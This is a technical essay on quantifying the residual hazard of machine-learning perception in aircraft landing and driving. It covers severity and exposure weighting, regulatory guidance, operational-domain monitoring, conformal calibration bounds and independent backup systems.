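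### From wrong outputs to accidents

A wrong output does not always cause an accident. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore define residual hazard more broadly than Dario and colleagues do:

residual hazard = Σ p(x) · (safety with a perfect model − safety with the real model and its monitor)

Here p(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and "safety" is a score for all the consequences of the model's output. The formula thus includes both exposure and severity. For example, misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is more severe than confusing two similar speed limits. R is a coarser version of the formula that groups inputs into types. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* later used the same framework to compare driving monitors.

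Guerin and colleagues applied two definitions of safety to a simulated car with an emergency brake. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the camera images had a fault such as smoke, sun flare or shifted pixels. The table gives the results when they counted images with detection errors and when they counted collisions:

| What counts as harm | Harm prevented by the monitor | Harm remaining | Loss of availability |
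|---|---|---|---|
| Images with detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first measure, the monitor dealt with three quarters of the hazard with little downside, but by the second it prevented only half of the collisions and kept the car stopped most of the time. The sample is small, since only about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor. Still, the gap between the two measures is a good reason not to use the share of wrong images as q.

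False alarms can also cause harm, and R does not count them. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested monitors that reject dangerous landing zones for a drone. On images with shifted pixels, adding two monitors to the basic one reduced the share of dangerous zones missed from 31% to 18%, but the severity-weighted safety gain also fell, from 0.134 to 0.053. The combination rejected 27% of the safe zones, up from 14%, and a drone that has rejected every zone opens its parachute wherever it is.

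A runway detector could likewise bring R to zero by flagging every image, so a complete sum would need another term for the harm from needless go-arounds.

The drone study also shows how much s depends on judgement. It gives trees a hazard score of 3, unidentified background 2, people 1 and low vegetation 0. People score low because the drone comes down by parachute. After scaling, a zone full of trees has a hazard of 0.5, while a zone containing any road or building has a hazard of 1. Changing one constant in the formula from 0.5 to 0.8 would make the road five times as hazardous as the trees instead of twice. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet acknowledge that other applications may need different values.

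Later metrics for road vehicles tie severity more closely to physical quantities:

- Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine an object's speed, direction, distance and size with the damage that a collision could cause, and produce a single score.
- *EPSM* (2025) scores separately how necessary it is to detect an object and how severe a collision would be. A pedestrian within about 5 to 6 metres gets the highest score for necessity.
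- *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the hardest braking that a missed object would demand, and separately the speed lost to persistent false detections.

These metrics apply to missed objects, not missed OOD inputs. A tester could still use them to estimate s and q by running the network on the images that the OOD detector accepted.

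*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calculates the risk of a perception error by following its effects through the controller. One example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the camera system reports 0.4, the motor still pushes in the right direction. If the system reports zero, the motor does nothing and the pendulum may fall. Both errors are 0.2 radians, but only the second is dangerous. Including this risk in the training of an aircraft's camera system for detecting other aircraft helped reduce the simulated collision risk by up to 37%.

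Such calculations require a model of the whole system, including the controller. Ferreira and colleagues call the effect of perception errors on a whole system's safety "an unsolved problem".

### How exposure drives the result

Even with perfect values for s, m and q, the assessor needs λ. Three conditions from Dario and colleagues' corruption suite are enough to show its influence. The residual hazard is 0.327 for frosted blur at level 2, 0.062 for fog at level 2 and zero for strong Gaussian noise. If all errors are equally severe, the weighted result depends on how the shifted images divide among the three:

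| Frosted blur | Fog | Strong noise | Weighted residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.082 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.268 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.039 |

The highest result is almost seven times the lowest, although the detector, the network and the test images are the same. Dario and colleagues describe the corruptions as "relatively rare in practice" but give no frequencies. The total frequency of shifted images is also unknown. If estimates range from one landing in 100 to one in 10,000, R varies by another factor of 100.

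An assessor who knows nothing about the mix of conditions has to allow for all the weight falling on the worst one. The cautious estimate is then 0.327, the value for frosted blur alone. If severities differ, the estimate is the largest product of severity and residual hazard. In both cases the weighting only identifies the worst condition in the suite, and a condition outside the suite could be worse.

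Knowing even roughly how common each type of shift is can lower the worst possible result. If inspectors checked windscreens and lenses and found that frosted blur accounts for at most 20% of the shifted images in this example, that result would fall to 0.2 × 0.327 + 0.8 × 0.062, or about 0.115. They would first have to establish what real damage corresponds to level 2.

Corso and colleagues use conditional value at risk, a compromise between the average and the worst case that averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 20% of shifted images, it is 0.195 for the first mix in the table and 0.327 for the second. The result still depends on the exposure shares, because they determine which images make up the worst 20%.

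The same choice arises in satellite navigation. In *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, Pullen, Walter and Enge (2011) distinguish average risk, which weights conditions by their probability, from specific risk, which assumes that a credible bad condition is present. They argue that road and marine users do not need the conservatism built into these systems for aviation, and would get smaller error bounds and better availability without it. Average risk may therefore be a reasonable measure for ships and cars even where it would be unacceptable for aircraft.

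### Why severity categories do not offset one another

The FAA applies its limits to each failure condition separately, so a good record on minor events does not help an applicant meet the limit for a catastrophic one. It does not require applicants to calculate probabilities for minor conditions.

A weighted sum does give such credit. Suppose that a catastrophic failure counts 10,000 times as much as a major one, to match the ratio of their limits. Two invented aircraft each have ten major failure conditions and one catastrophic condition:

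| | Each major condition, per flight hour | Catastrophic condition, per flight hour | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Aircraft B | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Aircraft B has the lower sum because its rate of major failures is low, even though its catastrophic failure is nine times as frequent as the limit allows.

A larger weight for catastrophic failures would not solve this. With a weight of one million, aircraft B would fail the comparison. But an aircraft whose major failures were ten times too frequent would have the same sum as aircraft A if its catastrophic failure was ten times rarer than the limit. With any finite weights, a low enough rate of one kind of failure can offset some excess in another.

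The FAA aims for no catastrophic failures in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Reducing the number of minor or major failures does not help meet that aim. A weighted sum could still help a manufacturer choose between two designs that both meet every limit.

An assessor can keep the useful part of the proposal by replacing s with a separate sum for each failure condition j:

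H_j = Σ λ_k · m_k · q_kj

where q_kj is the chance that a missed input of type k leads to failure condition j. Each H_j then has its own limit. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) works in the opposite direction, from an acceptable collision risk back to the detection performance that a camera system needs. This avoids severity weights, but the separate sums still require λ.

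### Flight phase, crew and backups

No shift type has a fixed severity, because the severity of a missed detection depends on when in the approach it occurs. The crew has more than a minute to notice a wrong position at the start of the approach, but only about two seconds at the near end of Dario and colleagues' approach cone, 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. The same missed detection could therefore be minor early in the approach and catastrophic just before touchdown.

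The FAA accounts for this by including the phase of flight and any relevant adverse conditions in its definition of a failure condition. A safety assessment would therefore treat a wrong runway position in clear air separately from the same error in fog. The error is more serious in fog because fog can hide the runway from the pilots as well as from the camera.

The assessor also cannot multiply q by the chance that the pilots fail to notice, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. Applicants instead verify that the system gives an indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can act in time. If all three hold, the analysis treats the corrective action as successful. But a missed detection produces no alarm, so the analysis can assume this only if the crew has another cue, such as a warning that the camera and satellite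 positions disagree.

Adding such a comparison could turn a hazardous error into a routine go-around, which would lower R without any change to the OOD detector. R therefore describes a whole aircraft system under stated conditions, so a supplier could not quote it as a property of the detector.

### Ranking conditions for testing

Weighting is more useful for deciding what to test next, because a ranking requires only rough ratios. Frosted blur at level 2 has 5.3 times the residual hazard of fog at level 2. If errors in the two conditions are equally severe, frosted blur should be tested first unless that level of fog is more than 5.3 times as common. If errors in fog are ten times as severe, fog should be tested first unless frosted blur is about twice as common. The tester may be able to decide which to test first without knowing either frequency exactly.

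Removing harmless misses changes the size of the differences between conditions more than it changes their order. In Dario and colleagues' suite, the seven conditions with the highest missed-detection rates also have the seven highest residual hazards, in the same order. Exposure and severity are therefore more likely than q to change the testing priorities for this detector.

Corso and colleagues offer some evidence that this use of weighting works. They collected more training data in states where a perception error would raise the risk most, and less in states where perfect perception would not change the outcome. With 50 training examples, uniform sampling kept the pendulum upright for an average of 152 out of 500 time steps, while weighted sampling kept it upright for all 500 in every trial. A runway team could likewise concentrate its test flights on conditions where a missed image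 would change the outcome of the landing.

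## What a safety assessment can claim without a single figure

A ranking of conditions helps a developer decide what to test, but a regulator has to decide whether the aircraft is safe enough to fly. An applicant who cannot give one missed-detection rate for all conditions can still offer measured rates for a list of conditions, an operating domain narrow enough to enforce with ordinary sensors, a statistical bound from calibration runs, or an independent backup. These claims rest on different assumptions and can be combined.

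### What regulators ask for

EASA's main guidance is its concept paper on Level 1 and Level 2 machine-learning applications, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. The paper isn't binding and isn't, in its own words, "definitive or detailed guidance", but EASA can refer to it in a particular aircraft's certification project.

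The paper distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the operational domain (OD), which sets the conditions for the whole system. The ODD includes the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, a runway network might accept more haze close to the runway than far from it. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) explains that EASA's objectives require developers to monitor both the ODD limits and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

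EASA leaves the choice of method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an objective that applicants should define the ODD's parameters and trace them to those of the OD. It also notes that no regulatory guidance covers the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025, and the comment period ended in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September and that a second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. The June 2026 issue of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems ("advanced automation" in EASA's terms).

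Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025 and described it as a process standard, which suggests that it is more about how developers work than about numerical performance. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as under development.

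In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. The FAA sets probability limits for failure conditions of the aircraft, not for its detectors.

None of these documents appears to ask for a numerical missed-detection rate. The applicant therefore has to decide how much the detector contributes to the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues explain that the claims in a safety case hold only inside the system's operational design domain, and that OOD detection helps to show when the system has left it. The system should also log any violations of its safety requirements, since these could invalidate the case, and the developer should plan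 the response to each alarm in advance. The detector can be used in these ways even if its missed-detection rate is unknown, but an assessor who lowers the estimated hazard rate to account for the hazards it catches needs a figure for that rate.

### Listed conditions, and m = 1 for everything else

The most direct claim is a table that gives a measured m for each listed condition, together with its confidence limit and the false alarm rate. For unlisted inputs, the assessor gives the detector no credit and sets m to 1. Nobody has tested how the network behaves on those inputs either, so q is also 1, and the hazard sum becomes

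hazard rate ≤ Σ λ_k · m_k · q_k + λ_u

where the sum covers the listed conditions and λ_u is the frequency of unlisted inputs.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, propose a similar term for machine-learning components in general. They add the probability that the component operates outside its intended scope, p_oos, to the bound on its failure probability:

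P(unsafe failure) ≤ p_test · (1 − p_oos) + p_oos

Here p_test is the upper confidence limit for the failure rate in tests within the scope. Kläs and colleagues assume that every input outside the scope causes a failure, because there are infinitely many such inputs and no test could represent them.

Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on German roads and may miss at most 0.2% of them, at a confidence level of 99.99%. If the car never left the intended scope, the network would pass with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images. The allowance shrinks as the assumptions become more realistic:

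| Assumption | Highest permitted p_test |
|---|---|
| The car never leaves the intended scope | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are out of scope | 0.15% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are also wrong | 0.05% |

Kläs and colleagues say that p_oos usually cannot be estimated from statistics alone, so experts have to judge it cautiously. In their example it also rises over time, because sign designs and street scenes change. A safety case that uses p_oos would therefore need an expiry date or regular updates.

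The limit of 0.2% leaves room for such a term, but a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour leaves very little. If unlisted inputs arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λ_u · T). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁷ or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% at that rate, so

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

The same calculation gives the hours needed for the other severity classes:

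| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Hours without an unlisted input |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

For a landing function, the hours are in effect landings. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each land five times a day would need more than 16 years to complete 30 million landings. If one unlisted input occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to 47 million landings. These figures also assign the whole limit to λ_u, leaving nothing for the listed conditions.

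A clean record this long is unlikely. In the invented example with the Good–Turing estimate, about one approach in 800 brought a new type of OOD condition.

Broader entries in the table lower λ_u, but an entry such as "reduced visibility" has the same weakness as any other average over a mixture of conditions.

The developer could avoid the list by counting hazardous outputs in service. Showing that their rate is below 10⁻⁷ would also take 30 million landings without a hazardous output, so for severe failures the table helps only if other evidence limits λ_u. For minor failures, 3,000 such landings would be enough, which is a realistic trial.

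### A narrower ODD that ordinary sensors can enforce

A developer can reduce λ_u by letting the network operate only in conditions that simple sensors can check. Torens and colleagues tried this in flight at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), using a drone to represent an air taxi. A network looked through a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, represented by puppets. If the network found anyone, the aircraft had to abort the landing.

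They set tighter limits for the network than for the aircraft, on the basis of the available training data and engineering judgement:

| Parameter | Aircraft (OD) | Network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield, depending on the phase of the mission |

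The OD limits height, speed and camera tilt because people look smaller from higher up, speed blurs the picture, and a tilted camera changes a person's outline. The zones keep the background uniform, because trees, cars and houses would make the task harder. The OD also requires daylight and good weather.

Other monitors check the same four image properties as the detector of Dario and colleagues. They use fixed limits to reject extremely dark or blurred images, and a second set of limits based on the distribution of the training images. Torens and colleagues conclude from flights over one airfield that ODD monitoring can support both the performance and the safety of the operation. The flights are good evidence that the approach works in practice, but they cannot establish a rate anywhere near 10⁻⁷.

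A limit on altitude or position is useful to an assessor because its m can be calculated. In an invented example, the monitor raises an alarm when the altimeter reads more than 50 metres, and the developer has tested the network up to 55 metres. If the altimeter's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the monitor misses an aircraft at 55 metres only when the reading is at least 5 metres too low. The probability of this is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. Real errors may have heavier tails, and an altimeter can fail completely, but the aviation industry has long experience with both problems.

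Position checks can also replace some difficult image checks. If the runway system works only at airports on an approved list, satellite positioning can exclude all the others, so no image detector is needed to identify unfamiliar airports. Kläs and colleagues use satellite positioning the same way in their stop-sign example. They assume that half of all out-of-scope uses occur because the car has left Germany, and that the position check catches 99% of these. The check therefore removes 49.5% of out-of-scope cases, which lowers the out-of-scope term from 0.05% to about 0.025%.

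The claim is weakest for the other half of the out-of-scope cases, which the rules do not exclude. A truck on the runway, fresh paint or a dirty lens can occur at an approved airport, at the right altitude and in daylight. In the Good–Turing example, the rules would have to exclude more than 99.99% of the new conditions to bring their frequency below 10⁻⁷. A very narrow ODD, such as one runway in clear weather with an inspection before every landing, might come closer, but the system would then be of little use to most airlines.

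Narrow limits also leave gaps that something else has to cover. The DLR network's ODD ends at 20 metres, so the network has to finish its check before the aircraft descends any further. If someone walked onto the pad after that, the aircraft would need another way to detect them.

### Conformal bounds from calibration runs

Conformal calibration can limit a detector's miss rate without assuming that its scores follow any particular distribution. It does assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases, or more exactly that the two sets together are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely.

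The basic calculation is short:

1. Collect N independent runs in which the network's error became too large.
2. Record the detector's score in each run at the moment when this happened.
3. Set the alarm threshold at the j-th lowest of these N scores.
4. The score in a new run with such an error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is

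m = j / (N + 1)

if no two scores are equal. With 50 runs, the lowest possible guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. A guarantee of 10⁻⁴ would take 9,999 runs.

A poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one, because the threshold adjusts to its scores. But it has a higher false alarm rate, because its threshold has to be so low that it also flags many ordinary runs.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated test manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other. The aircraft's exact characteristics varied from run to run. A run counted as unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that happened. The monitor predicted the aircraft's state from the last three measurements and compared the prediction with known safe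 and unsafe examples.

Feldman and colleagues calibrated the monitor on ten datasets with 50 unsafe runs each and tested it on 500 runs. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit at every setting. The monitor was meant to detect dangerous manoeuvres, not unfamiliar images, so the result supports the calibration method but gives no miss rate for an OOD detector.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected. If the threshold is the lowest of 50 scores, the average m is 2%, but a particular monitor has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of an m above 5%. The 95% upper limit on m is 5.8%, close to the 6% that the 3/n rule gives for 50 cases without a miss. A developer who wants 95% confidence in an m of 10⁻⁴ therefore still needs about 30,000 cases, and this method requires that the network failed in every one. If the network fails on one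 landing in 1,000, collecting them in service would take about 30 million landings.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, extend the bound to deployments that differ from the calibration runs:

m ≤ δ + 1 / (N + 1) + TV

Here δ is a tolerance that the developer chooses, and N is again the number of calibration runs with a perception fault. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of faults in calibration and in service. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

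The bound covers a whole run rather than a single image. The monitor succeeds if it raises an alarm by the time the network's error first exceeds a stated size. Each run contributes only one case, which avoids the problem of correlated images. This criterion also defines a miss by the error in the output, much as the satellite-navigation limits do.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the simulator also produced rain, snow and darkness. They counted an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in sideways position as a fault. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce ordinary images and reproduces unfamiliar ones less well. When the detector raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop.

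Calibration used 100 runs and testing used 900. The measured miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for bounds as low as 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The weather in the test and calibration runs came from the same distribution, so the total variation distance (TV) was zero by design.

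A new shift increases TV. If a detector has a calibrated bound of 5% and 10% of the faults in service come from a new cause that looks nothing like the calibration data, TV is 10% and the bound rises to 15%. If the detector misses all the new faults and 5% of the old ones, m is 14.5%, close to the bound. If every fault in service has such a cause, the bound exceeds 100% and the assessor must again assume m = 1.

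Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tightly bound TV without further assumptions. If m is 10⁻⁴, the assessor must show that TV is below 10⁻⁴, which requires detailed knowledge of faults that have not happened yet. The method is more useful for changes that the developer can anticipate. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an aircraft whose network was trained on American runways and is about to operate in Europe. The developer could use data from some trial runs in Europe to recalibrate the monitor before service begins, which would take far less data than retraining the network.

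### An independent backup that carries the numbers

The assessor can also leave the OOD detector out of the calculation and rely on a separate system that doesn't use the camera network. Torens and colleagues describe an established design for this from the standards organisation ASTM. A safety monitor checks the outputs of a complex function against preset limits and switches control to a simpler recovery function if an output exceeds them.

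On a runway approach, the monitor could compare the camera's position with one from satellite and inertial sensors, and order a go-around if they disagree by too much. Let r be the probability per landing that the network gives a dangerously wrong position, whatever the cause, and b the probability that the comparison fails to reveal it. The requirement for a hazardous failure is then

r · b ≤ 10⁻⁷

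If r is 10⁻³, b must be no more than 10⁻⁴. About 3,000 independent landings without a dangerous error would support this value of r with 95% confidence. Evidence for b could come from equipment that already has specified missed-detection limits, such as GBAS. An assessor would not have to describe every image the camera might deliver to support either number.

If the backup in this design takes over only when the OOD detector raises an alarm, every miss leaves the faulty network in control, and the calculation must include m again. The comparison therefore has to run throughout the approach, whether or not the detector has raised an alarm. The taxiing system of Sinha and colleagues does not meet this condition. Its brakes work independently of the network, but the decision to apply them depends on the detector, so its safety guarantee includes the conformal bound.

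The assumption of independence needs the most scrutiny. Suppose the camera software and the comparison use the same runway database, and errors in it cause one in 100 of the dangerous positions. The comparison would miss all of these, since both calculations would contain the same mistake. The hazard rate from this cause alone would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵ per landing, which is 100 times the limit.

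The backup also needs a safe escape route. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that lost its vision while attempting to land. A planner that had assumed reliable vision crashed the drone, but one that had kept an escape route open at every step flew it away safely. In another simulation, where the drone had to cross a busy road, their planner made it slow down and wait on one side until it had found a route from which it could always reach safe ground. When a different planner looked for an escape only after the failure, the drone came down on the road. A runway system would similarly have to keep a go-around possible for as long as it relies on the camera.

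A practical objection is that a backup good enough to support the safety claim may make the camera unnecessary. Airlines would gain most from a camera at airports without a precise satellite landing aid, but the comparison between the camera and the backup is also weakest there. Close to the ground, the backup's position may be accurate enough to reveal gross errors but too coarse to reveal smaller ones that are still dangerous.

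Kläs and colleagues recommend learned out-of-scope detectors as a last line of defence. However, they consider it questionable to include them in a numerical argument, because developers have no representative data from outside the scope. The assessment also has to allow for the needless go-arounds that the detector causes.

An OOD detector can also warn that conditions differ from those in which the developer measured r, so the estimate may no longer apply. If a new type of runway lighting made the network fail on every landing at one airport, r would be 1 there, and the hazard rate would be 10⁻⁴ per landing even with the backup working as specified. An alarm on the first few approaches could lead the airline to suspend the system at that airport. Nobody can say in advance how likely such an alarm is, so the assessor would give no numerical credit for it.
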